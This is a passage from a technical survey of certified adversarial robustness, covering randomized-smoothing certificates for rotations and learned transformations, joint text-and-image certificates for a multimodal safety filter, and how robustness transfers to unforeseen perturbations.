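Someone who receives a possibly rotated image x′ does not have the original x. This doesn't matter for ℓp noise, because if the smoothed classifier is certified in a ball of radius r around x′ and x lies within r of x′, it gives both images the same label. Fischer and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for rotations, because rotating x′ back does not restore x. A certificate computed from clean test images measures how often the classifier withstands the attack, but it does not certify the prediction for a particular received image.

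Fischer and colleagues add noise to the angle, so they must account for the difference between rotating an image twice and rotating it once by the sum of the angles. They bound the ℓ2 size of this difference by a number E and use ordinary Gaussian smoothing to make the base classifier robust to it. This puts one smoothed classifier inside another, so every random rotation needs its own vote over noisy copies.

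Their three defences differ in how they obtain E. The heuristic version ignores the interpolation error. The distributional version estimates E from training images, and its guarantee holds for a random new image with a known probability. The individual version computes intervals that contain every original image that an allowed rotation could have turned into x′, then bounds the error for all of them at once. Only this version gives a guarantee for each received image without assumptions about where the image came from, but it takes more computation and gives looser bounds.

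They report certifying rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of ImageNet. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the distributional method certified 22% of inputs for the same range, while their own method certified 63.6%. On the full ImageNet, the distributional method certified 16%, and only against an attacker who picks the angle at random.

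### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur and pixelation are not resolvable, and analysing them one by one is difficult. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation. The imitation has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the parameters θ, F₂ encodes the image x and H produces the transformed image. In the encoded space, changing the parameters only adds a different vector, much like adding noise to an image.

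Applying the imitation twice still doesn't equal applying it once, so Hao and colleagues add a second source of noise, with as many dimensions as the image, to the sum of the two encodings. This noise hides the part of the transformation that is not resolvable. The price is a factor M* by which they divide the certified radius:

M* = max √(1 + D²).

Here D measures the difference between how a small change of parameters moves the encoding through F₁ and how it moves the encoding through an image that the attacker has already transformed. If the two movements are always the same, D is 0 and the radius is the same as for a resolvable transformation. If D reaches 1, the radius shrinks by a factor of 1.41. M* depends only on the imitation, so one can compute it without the classifier.

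The certificate directly covers the network's imitation of the transformation. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of the approximation error and argue that it is negligible in practice. A strict guarantee for the real transformation requires a bound on that error for every parameter in the range, and low error on sampled parameters does not provide one. In principle, the same construction covers compositions, since θ can hold the parameters of a whole chain of transformations and the network can learn to imitate the chain.

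### Choosing between bounds and votes

Yang and colleagues' certificates have no failure probability, and the certified network classifies an image in a single run, whereas a smoothed classifier may need up to 10,000. Li and colleagues needed up to about 200 seconds to certify an image on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues needed at most 2.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, though on a much faster graphics card.

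Smoothing certifies larger ranges and larger images. For a 10-degree rotation on CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies 70.6% and CGT 63.2%, though the networks and test images differ. Li and colleagues also ran DeepG on rotations of up to 30 degrees; it certified 10.6%, and their own method certified 63.6%. Only the smoothing methods have results on ImageNet.

Deterministic verifiers need a grid over all the parameters together. Smoothing needs no grid for resolvable transformations, so certifying the four-way composition takes about as much computation as certifying a single blur. But smoothing does need a grid for rotation combined with scaling. With 556 samples along each axis, that grid would contain about 309,000 transformed images, each needing up to 10,000 votes. Li and colleagues did not report this combination. They also argue that compositions of more than two transformations often produce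 images that even people find hard to recognise.

All of these figures date from 2022 or earlier, and the newer CURE and UCAN train for ℓp norms only. The rotation certificate uses the network only through its votes at the sampled angles, so one of the stronger smoothed classifiers from the previous section could be substituted without changing the proof, provided that it also stays accurate on rotated images.

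## Certificates for changes of different kinds made together

A single certificate can cover both a rotation and pixel noise because both change the pixels, so one ball of pixel changes can enclose them. Some classifiers also take text as input, and a ball of pixel changes cannot include a changed word. For instance, a content filter may classify an image together with its caption, and an attacker can edit both. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that separate certificates for the words and the pixels do not protect against this attacker, and they derive one certificate that covers both changes.

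### Why two separate certificates are not enough

The base filter labels a pair of text and image "safe" or "unsafe". The smoothed filter runs the base filter on many noisy copies of the pair, each made by replacing words at random and adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image. It returns "unsafe" if the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold τ, which is one half in an ordinary majority vote. As before, the certificate uses only p_A, the share of "unsafe" votes for the unmodified input, so it must hold for every base filter with that share.

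The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies this worst filter. For each noisy copy z, the likelihood ratio is

γ(z) = (probability of z after the attack) / (probability of z before the attack).

The worst case is a filter that votes "unsafe" on the copies with the lowest ratios γ, because the attack reduces their probability by the largest factor. To construct this filter, one sorts the copies by γ and labels them "unsafe" from the lowest ratio upwards until their total probability before the attack reaches p_A. Their total probability after the attack is the lowest share of "unsafe" votes that any filter with the same p_A can have.

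If the text noise and the image noise are independent, the ratio for a pair is the product of the two separate ratios, so their logarithms add up. Delattre and colleagues' counterexample has a text part z₁ with only two possible values, a and b, and an image part z₂ that is a single number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The attacker shifts the image part by r. The ratio is 1 for a and a large number M for b, and

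log γ(z₁, z₂) = log γ₁(z₁) + r·z₂ − r²/2.

The worst filter votes "unsafe" when this sum is below some limit. The limit on z₂ is therefore higher when the text is a than when it is b, so no pair of separate limits, one for the text and one for the image, describes that region.

The ratios in this example need a small correction because they must average to 1 over the noisy copies of the unmodified input. The ratio for a therefore has to be below 1 if b can occur. The argument works equally well with ratios of 1/4 for a and 4 for b, which result when the noise swaps a and b with a probability of 20% and the attacker changes the original text from a to b.

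Suppose p_A is 90%, r is 1 and the filter uses a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of "unsafe" votes after each attack for the filter that is worst against both attacks together. The last column gives the lowest percentage any filter with the same p_A could have.

| Attack | This filter | Lowest for any filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Text only | 61 | 60 |
| Image only | 80 | 61 |
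| Text and image | 32 | 32 |

Each certificate succeeds separately, because 60% and 61% are above one half, yet the two attacks together flip the label. The linear classifier in the first section failed in the same way when two harmless changes added up. The filter in this example votes "unsafe" if z₂ is below 2.80 and the text is a, or if z₂ is below 0.03 and the text is b. A calculation with separate limits would have to use a limit of 1.28 on z₂ for both texts, and would give a share of 61% after both attacks and wrongly certify the input.

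### One threshold for both parts

Delattre and colleagues' theorem computes the worst share for a given text attack and an image change of ℓ2 size r. Let p₁(z₁ | x₁) be the probability that the noise turns the text x₁ into z₁, and let x₁′ be the attacked text. The theorem first requires the threshold t for which

Σ p₁(z₁ | x₁)·Φ(c(z₁)) = p_A, with c(z₁) = (r²/2 + σ²·(log t − log γ₁(z₁))) / (σr),

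where the sum runs over all noisy texts. The worst share is then

V = Σ p₁(z₁ | x₁′)·Φ(c(z₁) − r/σ).

The number c(z₁) is the limit on the image noise, in units of σ, for copies with the text z₁. The attack moves the image by r/σ towards this limit and also changes how often each text occurs. In the example, t = 2.49 gives the limits 2.80 and 0.03.

The Gaussian noise on the image ensures that exactly one t satisfies the equation. With text alone, the probability that γ is at most t rises in steps. In the example it is 80% for any t between 1/4 and 4, and 100% from 4 upwards. No t gives 90%, so the worst filter has to vote "unsafe" on half of the copies with text b. With Gaussian noise on the image, the ratios for each text spread over all positive numbers, and no single ratio has a positive probability, so the left side of the equation rises continuously from 0 to 1 and equals p_A exactly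 once.

A larger image change never raises V, so the worst case under an ℓ2 budget of ε is a change of size ε. The image noise multiplies each text ratio by a random factor with mean 1, and this factor varies more as r grows. V adds up the lowest ratios, which become lower when the factor varies more. If the text does not change, the theorem reduces to Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate.

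Applying the two separate bounds in sequence also gives a valid joint guarantee, without the theorem. In the example, the text attack leaves a share of at least 60%, and the image change then leaves at least 23%. The theorem gives at least 32%. To keep a majority under both attacks, p_A must be at least 95.1% by the theorem and 96.0% by the sequence of bounds, compared with 87.5% for the text attack alone and 84.1% for the image attack alone. The theorem's advantage is therefore modest here, but its bound is the best possible if p_A is all we know.

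### Computing the certificate

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the base filter on 10,000 noisy copies and compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99% confidence.
2. List the text attacks that change at most d tokens (words or parts of words).
3. For each attack, set r = ε and find log t by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the solution. Use the lower end of the final interval, so that rounding can only make the certificate weaker.
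4. Compute V for each attack.
5. Take the smallest V over all text attacks, and certify the label if it is above τ.

To find the largest certifiable image budget, one repeats steps 3 to 5 with a second bisection over ε. (One of the paper's appendices reverses this search by treating V as rising with r, which contradicts the theorem.)

If the noise replaces each token with probability β by a random other token, all attacks that change the same number of tokens have the same worst share, so the list in step 2 needs only one representative of them. The ratio for a noisy text then depends only on how many of the d positions differ from the original and how many differ from the attacked text. The sums therefore have on the order of d² terms, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The calculation takes less than a second, while running the filter on the noisy copies takes about 500 seconds per input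 on an H100 graphics processor. Smoothing the image alone takes 156 seconds.

Noise that replaces tokens with a fixed blank symbol gives a weak certificate. If even one of the d attacked tokens survives, the copy shows whether the attack took place, and the worst filter can exploit this. Only copies in which all d tokens are blank are useful, and they occur with probability β^d, or 1.6% for β = 0.25 and d = 3. For attacks that append text, Delattre and colleagues replace tokens with random ones, but this makes little difference with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A noisy text rarely contains an attacker's token by chance, so the worst share is still at most about β^d. With β = 0.25, a majority vote therefore could not certify against even one changed token.

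### Results on tabular data and a safety filter

As a sanity check, Delattre and colleagues certified a linear classifier on Adult, a census dataset with numerical and categorical columns. The attacker could change up to d categorical entries and shift the standardised numerical values by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. With d = 0, more than 30% of the test cases had a certificate at ε = 1.9, but with d = 2, none had one beyond ε = 0.75.

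The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether text and images are safe. The test cases came from Hateful Memes, a dataset in which a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful together. Delattre and colleagues removed captions that the model found unsafe by themselves, erased the text from the pictures with an image editor, and kept the 400 pairs that the model called unsafe only in combination. They reported results for 100 cases in which at least one method had certified something, so the figures overstate how often certification works.

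The attacker appends up to d tokens to the text and changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The table shows the average certified budgets.

| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both together | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius in the last row is for one appended token. When the attacker could append three tokens and move the image by 0.5, the certified rate was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. With five or more tokens, the certified rate was almost zero.

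These radii depend heavily on the threshold. Delattre and colleagues set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the smoothed filter flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe. For an image attack alone, the certified radius is σ·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), and with this τ the second term adds 3.91σ. With σ = 1.0, an evenly split vote (p_A = 0.5) gives a radius of 3.91, compared with zero under a majority vote. A low threshold suits a filter that should rarely miss unsafe content, but it can cause false alarms. Delattre and colleagues checked that image noise alone does not trigger the "unsafe" label, but they report no false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless inputs.

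Their own attack shows how much the threshold matters. They optimised the appended text and the image change together, within the certified budgets, on 20 cases. The reported "safe" share was about 74%, far below the 99.995% needed to break a certificate but enough to overturn a majority vote. (The paper defines this figure inconsistently, and only this reading fits its conclusion that the certificates held.)

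The certificate for appended text also has a practical gap, because the noise corrupts only the appended tokens and the smoothed filter must therefore know where the original text ends. A filter that knew this could delete everything after that point. Letting the attacker change tokens anywhere avoids this problem, but the joint certificate then covers only 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Part of this weakness is unavoidable, because changing one word, such as "love" to "hate", can change the correct label.

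Raising the replacement rate β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average certified budget from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens but lowered the share of certified cases from 82% to 59%. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, so the sample may have been as small as 17 cases. In MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 cases, only 7.5% were unsafe purely because of the combination of text and image. The average certified budgets for these were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

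### Two other kinds of joint attack

Two earlier methods also certify inputs with several parts, but against different attackers.

| Method | What the attacker may do | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| MMCert | Change a limited number of elements in each part, to any value | Random samples of elements |
| COMMIT | Choose one physical parameter that alters every part | Gaussian on every part |
| Hybrid smoothing | Change a few tokens, and all pixels slightly | Random tokens and Gaussian |

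Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, let the attacker add, delete or modify up to r_i elements in each part i, such as pixels of an image or frames of a sound recording. Their classifier takes a vote over many random samples, each with k_i of the n_i elements of part i. If a sample contains no changed element, the attack has no effect on its vote. For modified elements, and apart from rounding, the label is safe if

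p_A − p_B ≥ 2·(1 − s),

where p_A and p_B are bounds on the vote shares of the top two labels and s is the probability that a sample contains no changed element in any part.

The probability s that a sample avoids every change is the product of the probabilities for the separate parts, so certifying robustness to the joint attack again requires a wider margin. Suppose each sample contains 100 of 10,000 pixels and 5 of 200 sound frames, and the attacker changes 20 pixels and 4 frames. A sample avoids the changed pixels with probability 82%, the changed frames with probability 90%, and both with probability 74%. To certify robustness, the vote shares must differ by 36 points for the pixel attack, 19 for the sound attack and 52 for both. A difference of 40 points would certify robustness to each attack separately but not to the two together.

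Sampling works best when the evidence is spread over many elements. Wang and colleagues tested it on finding the road in pairs of colour and depth images and on recognising emotions from video and sound. In both tasks it did better than an existing method for inputs with one part. Delattre and colleagues applied the same kind of sampling to about 100 of their meme cases, treating tokens and image patches as elements, and it certified none of them. The average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12% with half of the elements kept, and to 3.3% with a tenth kept. A meme's meaning can depend on one word and one detail of the picture, so a sample that lacks either looks harmless.

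The threshold for this baseline is unclear. If the average share is 12%, some cases must lie above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, yet the paper counts none above the threshold, so it must have used a higher one. The failure is still plausible at the low threshold, because when a sample keeps half of the tokens, a changed token appears in half of all samples, and a certificate against one changed token therefore requires a share above 50%.

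Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, consider a car that detects the vehicle in front with a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker chooses one number, the angle or the distance of that vehicle, and this changes the image and the scanned points together. As in the rotation certificate of the previous section, Huang and colleagues check a grid of parameter values and bound the distance from any other value to the grid. Let M_x and M_p be these bounds for the image and the points, and σ_x and σ_p the noise levels. The detector's output is a confidence score, so they use the median over noisy copies instead of a vote. For every allowed parameter, this median is at least the lowest value on the grid of the percentile

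Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the square root of the sum of their squares is 1.0, and the guarantee uses the 16th percentile. The squares add because dividing each part by its noise level reduces the whole input to one Gaussian problem. Random words cannot be rescaled this way, so the hybrid theorem must sum over texts.

In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues certified detection in up to 100% of cases under rotation, and a sufficient overlap between the vehicle's predicted and true positions in 53.23%. Their bounds between grid points assume that, within a small enough cell, no parameter value distorts the input more than the values at the cell's corners do. They checked this assumption empirically but did not prove it.

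### Several changes at once without certificates

Tests on robots also suggest, but do not prove, that robustness to separate changes may not carry over to their combination. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control in simulation, compares five control policies on eight tasks. The policies succeeded in 69.6 to 99.2% of attempts when each change was made alone, but in only 9.2 to 12.9% under three combinations of changes. All three combinations altered the shape and position of the opening into which an object had to fit. One also changed the object's colour, another added a delay between arm and gripper commands, and the third added both the same delay and a new table texture.

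The benchmark's creators note that a compound score below the weakest single score does not by itself prove an interaction, because independent failures also accumulate. If the failures were independent, the expected compound score would be the product of the single success rates. These products range from 45% to 87%, far above the measured scores, so independent failures cannot account for most of the drop.

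The cause may be the test set-up. Nearly all the compound scores are close to 12.5%, the score of a policy that always succeeds on one of the eight tasks and always fails on the other seven. Results from another compound setting in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also suggest a set-up problem. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put its load down, the five policies succeeded in 15 to 21% of attempts. When the robot's joints were also displaced, they succeeded in 60 to 81%. An extra disturbance should not help that much, so the compound runs probably used different versions of the changes from the single runs. Repeating the single changes with the same parameters as the compound runs would show how much of the drop comes from combining them.

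## Does certifying a union protect against attacks nobody listed?

A deployed classifier may face changes that its designers never listed, such as a sticker, artificial fog or a slight warp. The proof for a union covers such a change only if every image the change can produce lies inside the union. A network trained for a union may still be harder to attack, or easier to certify, under other perturbations. Experiments have found some transfer of this kind, but its size varies widely between perturbations and training methods.

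### What the proof covers

A union certificate on CIFAR-10 might cover any perturbation of size up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 or 1.0 in ℓ1. It then covers brightening every pixel value by 8/255, which lies in the ℓ∞ ball, even though this changes the image by 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1, far more than the budgets for those norms. Brightening by 9/255 lies outside all three balls, so the certificate does not cover it. The same is true of brightening by 8/255 and then changing a single pixel value by 0.5, although the certificate covers each of these two changes separately.

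The same check works for transformations with parameters. Changing the contrast by 1% and the brightness by 0.001 moves no pixel value by more than about 0.011, so an ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 (0.031) covers both. But even rotating an image by 1 degree and scaling it by 1% shifts the content near its border by about 0.3 pixels. At a sharp edge, this shift changes pixel values enough to leave the ℓ∞ ball, and usually the other two balls as well.

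In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal define an unforeseen adversary as one whose threat model strictly contains the threat model used in training. Robust accuracy against the larger set of perturbations cannot exceed robust accuracy against the smaller set. Certified accuracy on the smaller set is only a lower bound on robust accuracy there, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy against the larger set. For example, a network with a union certified accuracy of 26% could have a robust accuracy of 0% or 40% against an attacker with one more perturbation type.

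No general theorem can guarantee that robustness to the listed perturbations carries over to unlisted ones. Tramèr and Boneh give a distribution on which no classifier is robust to both ℓ∞ noise and shifts, so robustness to ℓ∞ noise doesn't imply robustness to shifts. They also cite earlier experiments in which increasing robustness to ℓ∞ noise reduced robustness to rotations and translations. Whether robustness carries over therefore depends on the data and the network, and has to be measured.

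### Rotations, shears and brightness

Jiang and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' verifier to certify CURE networks, which are trained only on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, against geometric transformations. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The four-way setting combines 1% scaling, 1° rotation, a 1% contrast change and a brightness shift of 0.001. The last row gives CGT's results from the section on image transformations, where Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting.

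| Training | Rotation 10° | Rotation 2°, shear 2% | Four-way | Average | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only (SABR) | 27.8 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 28.1 | 51.8 |
| ℓ2 only | 36.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 78.6 |
| CURE-Joint | 35.0 | 41.4 | 28.2 | 34.9 | 51.3 |
| CURE-Max | 33.7 | 39.0 | 23.3 | 32.0 | 51.5 |
| CURE-Random | 35.1 | 40.9 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 53.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 34.2 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 32.9 | 49.5 |
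| CGT | 63.2 | 51.0 | 42.3 | 52.2 | 70.1 to 80.5 |

All four CURE variants beat ℓ∞ training on average. CURE-Joint gains the most, 6.8 points, though the paper's abstract presents this gain as the accuracy reached. The caption of the published table names CURE-Scratch as the best on average, but CURE-Joint and CURE-Random have higher averages in the table. Jiang and colleagues attribute CURE-Scratch's advantage over CURE-Max to bound alignment and gradient projection. That advantage is 0.9 points, and CURE-Joint does better than CURE-Scratch without either technique.

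The verifier checked each setting separately, and the average doesn't measure how many images passed all three. For CURE-Joint, at most 28.2% did. Jiang and colleagues report no certificate for the union of the norm balls and the transformations.

ℓ2 training scored best on plain rotation but zero on the other two settings, probably because the verifier relies on IBP. CURE's ℓ2 training hardly trains on intervals, so IBP bounds on the resulting network are loose. In Yang and colleagues' grids, the intervals for the 10-degree rotation were about 120 times narrower than those for the four-way setting, and even loose bounds can succeed on such narrow intervals. The zeros are therefore failures to prove robustness, and nobody has shown that the ℓ2 network is easy to attack with these transformations.

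Intervals also explain why ℓ∞ training helps. At a budget of 8/255, the small box that SABR propagates in training gives each pixel an interval up to 0.044 wide, while the average interval in the four-way setting was 0.0064 wide. A network trained on the wide intervals has tight enough bounds on the narrow ones, provided that it classifies the transformed image correctly. CURE's networks classify only about half of the unmodified images correctly. CURE-Joint certified roughly 68%, 81% and 55% of those images in the three settings, while CGT certified 79%, 73% and 59% of the images it classified correctly. Much of the gap between CURE and CGT therefore comes from CURE's lower accuracy on unmodified images.

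This suggests a control experiment missing from the paper, which is to train a network for ℓ∞ alone at a budget between 2/255 and 8/255. An ℓ∞ network trained for 2/255 classifies 79.2% of unmodified images correctly, but its training intervals are only about 0.0016 wide, narrower than the average four-way interval. An intermediate budget might combine better accuracy with wide enough intervals. If the resulting network matched the CURE networks, a better choice of ℓ∞ budget would do as much as training on a second norm.

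On MNIST the gain almost disappears. The average over four settings was 63.4% for ℓ∞ training and 64.0% for CURE-Scratch, while CURE-Max and CURE-Random did slightly worse than ℓ∞ training. For translations of up to 2 pixels in each direction, the best CURE variant certified 24.3% and CGT certified 89.8%.

### From transformations back to norms

Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction by certifying CGT networks against norm balls on CIFAR-10 (2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1). Union certified accuracy was 1.6% for the network trained on rotations of 10 degrees, 18.1% for rotation with shear and 21.5% for the four-way setting, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch. They conclude that geometric robustness alone transfers poorly to norm-bounded perturbations.

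The low score of the rotation network fits the account above, since it was trained on the narrowest intervals. But training on several norms explains little of CURE's lead, because SABR training for ℓ∞ alone reached 60.3% at the same budgets. The paper gives the three CGT networks identical ℓ2 accuracies (22.8%) and identical ℓ1 accuracies (38.0%). Three separately trained networks are very unlikely to match to the decimal, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors.

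Jiang and colleagues suggest that the transfer occurs because norm-bounded perturbations can approximate many others. To support this, they normalised each network's output bounds, measured how much they overlapped with those of a CGT network, and took the maximum overlap in each batch.

| Setting | Overlap, ℓ∞ only | Overlap, CURE-Scratch | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 10° | 0.141 | 0.277 | 6.4 points |
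| Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 0.723 | 0.789 | 6.4 points |
| Four-way | 0.791 | 0.892 | 1.6 points |

CURE-Scratch has the higher overlap in every comparison, but more overlap did not come with higher accuracy. The overlap is highest in the four-way setting, where CURE-Scratch certified the fewest images and gained the least. Similar output bounds also don't show that the attacks are similar, so this is weak evidence for the explanation.

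### Patches and synonyms

A patch attack replaces a small square of the image with values the attacker chooses. A 2 × 2 patch on CIFAR-10 covers 12 values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the ℓ1 size of the change can reach 12. The networks in the patch test were trained for much smaller budgets than those in the geometric test, at 1/255 for ℓ∞ and 36/255 for ℓ2. Their ℓ1 test budget was 72/255, or 0.28. Their norm certificates cover almost no patches, so Jiang and colleagues used a verifier that Chiang and colleagues had built for patches. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

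| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CURE-Random | 16.0 | 72.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 10.1 | 77.4 |
| CURE-Joint | 0.2 | 68.5 |
| CURE-Max | 0.1 | 65.8 |
| ℓ∞ only (SABR) | 0.0 | 68.9 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CURE-Random's 16.0% is the largest gain on any unlisted perturbation in the paper. CURE-Joint and CURE-Max were trained on the same two norms but certified almost nothing, so training on two norms alone can't explain the gain. Each figure appears to come from one training run, and repeated runs would show whether the differences between variants are stable.

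The transfer is less surprising on MNIST because the threat models partly overlap. A 2 × 2 patch covers four pixels, and the ℓ1 budget of 2 includes every patch that changes those pixels by at most 2 in total. CURE-Scratch had the highest ℓ1 accuracy among the CURE variants and the highest patch accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues applied CURE to BERT, a language model, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They measured accuracy under attack because certifying a model of this size is not yet feasible. The perturbations in training were norm balls around the model's internal representation of a sentence, while the attacks at test time replaced words with synonyms. Under the PWWS attack, CURE-Scratch kept 28.4% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for ℓ∞ training and 14.6% for FLAT, an adversarial training method for text. Under TextFooler, the figures were 17.6%, 9.4%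 and 12.4%. The gains are clear, but the attacks still succeeded on most sentences, and a stronger attack could lower the figures further. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim universal certified robustness.

### Adversarial training against unforeseen attacks

Studies of adversarial training have tested transfer on more perturbation types, without certificates. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test called ImageNet-UA from six attacks that the defender is not supposed to train on. One is an ℓ1 attack, and another, Elastic, warps the image by moving each pixel a short distance. The other four are new:

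- JPEG changes the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format stores.
- Fog optimises the pattern of a simulated fog.
- Snow optimises the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped noise texture and optimises properties such as the angle of the stripes.

An attack can look harmless or overwhelming depending on its budget, so Kang and colleagues test six budgets per attack. The score for one attack is

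The score is 100 times the sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that networks adversarially trained against this attack reach.

A score of 50 means the network keeps half as much accuracy as specialists do. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. The table shows some results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with training budgets measured in brightness steps.

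| Training | Unmodified images | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against ℓ2 | Six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2, budget 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training for a single norm helps a good deal against attacks not used in training. ℓ∞ training at a budget of 4 triples the unforeseen score. Raising the budget from 4 to 32 improves the ℓ∞ score but lowers the unforeseen score by 10 points, which Kang and colleagues interpret as the network fitting ℓ∞ at the expense of generalisation. ℓ2 training reaches the best unforeseen score in the table, perhaps partly because one of the six attacks is an ℓ1 attack, and ℓ2 training protects against those better than ℓ∞ training does.

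Kang and colleagues also trained networks against several attacks together and found it hard to improve on ℓ2 training this way. This suggests that training against more perturbations may not steadily widen protection. Their earlier paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), found that training against elastic warps transfers poorly to other perturbation types and sometimes reduces robustness to them.

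The worst case looks much bleaker than these averages. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite a benchmark that tested defences for several attacks, and defences meant to generalise to unforeseen ones, against a wide range of attacks. The best defence kept 3.30% accuracy against the attack that worked best on it. This worst-case accuracy matters more than the average when the attacker can choose the type, just as union accuracy does for listed types.

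### One perceptual distance in place of a list

Listing perturbation types is an indirect way to describe the images that look the same to a person. Another approach is to define a distance that is small whenever two images look alike, and train against every change within a set distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed this in 2021, using LPIPS, a distance that runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations. Faint noise, a slight warp and a slight change of colour can all have a small LPIPS distance, so a single threat model could include types that nobody had listed.

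Dai and colleagues count such defences among those that do not yet give reasonable robustness across a wide range of attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) also object to building certificates on them. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, they argue that nobody can write down a general notion of visual similarity in a form that a proof could use. A learned distance leaves the decision to another network, which an attacker may also be able to fool. In the worst case, the attacker finds a change that people cannot see but that the similarity network rates as large, so it falls outside the certified set and the classifier may misclassify the image.

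Mangal and colleagues conclude that any certificate based on a similarity network's distance is unsound, which seems too strong. If the network is fixed, the set of images within distance ε is well defined, and a proof could cover all of it. The proof couldn't show that this set contains every image that looks the same as the original, but a proof for an ℓ∞ ball has the same limitation.

Bounding the similarity network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant may also protect against tiny changes that fool the network. If the constant is K, the set of all images within perceptual distance ε contains the entire ℓ2 ball of radius ε/K, so a certificate for the set would include an ordinary norm certificate. With ε = 0.5 and K = 1, it would cover the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 and possibly many warps and colour changes as well. Such a certificate would be hard to compute in practice, because a verifier would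 need tight bounds on a set whose shape depends on a second deep network.

### Updating the network after deployment

Dai and colleagues doubt that a fixed network can withstand every attack that people will invent, and propose judging defences by how quickly they recover. They call this adversarial resilience and define it by four conditions:

- The error on attacks already known stays below a threshold δ_k.
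- The error on a newly introduced attack stays below a looser threshold δ_u.
- Within a short time Δt, an updated network brings the error on the new attack below δ_k as well.
- Accuracy on unmodified inputs remains high throughout.

A defender who only sees the attacked inputs has neither their correct labels nor the original images. The attacker can also feed in misleading examples to spoil the defender's update, and learning the new attack may erase robustness to old ones. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an easier version of the problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender eventually learns how the new attack works, for instance from a published paper. The defender can then generate attacked training images with known labels. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents a defence for this setting and describes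 it as the first.

A certificate holds for one set of weights, so after any update the defender has to recompute the certificates for all earlier perturbation types. CURE-Finetune can add a norm to a certified network in a fifth of the usual training epochs, but it lost 6 points of ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10. A certified defence that repeatedly adds new kinds of perturbation would have to keep such losses from accumulating.

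### Whether small-norm certificates matter

If union certificates give no guarantee against most unlisted attacks, their value depends on how often attackers stay within the listed sets. Mangal and colleagues report two objections to norm balls from critics including Gilmer and colleagues (2018). The critics argue that the threat model is too weak because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. They also argue that it is too strong because it assumes the attacker controls every pixel, unlike someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed glasses and person detectors with patterned T-shirts, and Kang and colleagues point to advertisers who alter their ads to get past ad blockers.

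Mangal and colleagues defend norm certificates as a minimum requirement because a network that changes its answer in response to invisible noise is relying on something meaningless to people, whatever attackers do in practice. They also point out that a stronger attack cannot overturn a certificate for the set it covers, because the certificate is a proof. Under mild assumptions on the data, they prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any norm-bounded attacker, including one who uses a method invented later.

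A deployed classifier can also use the certificate to return a label only when it can certify the image it receives. This is safe if the attacker's change lies inside the certified ball, for the reason given in the section on image transformations, and the same holds for a union of balls. It can fail against an unlisted attack. Suppose a rotation turns a correctly classified "cat" into an image that the network labels "dog" with a wide margin. The rotated image passes certification because small noise doesn't change the label "dog", so the classifier returns the wrong label with a valid certificate.

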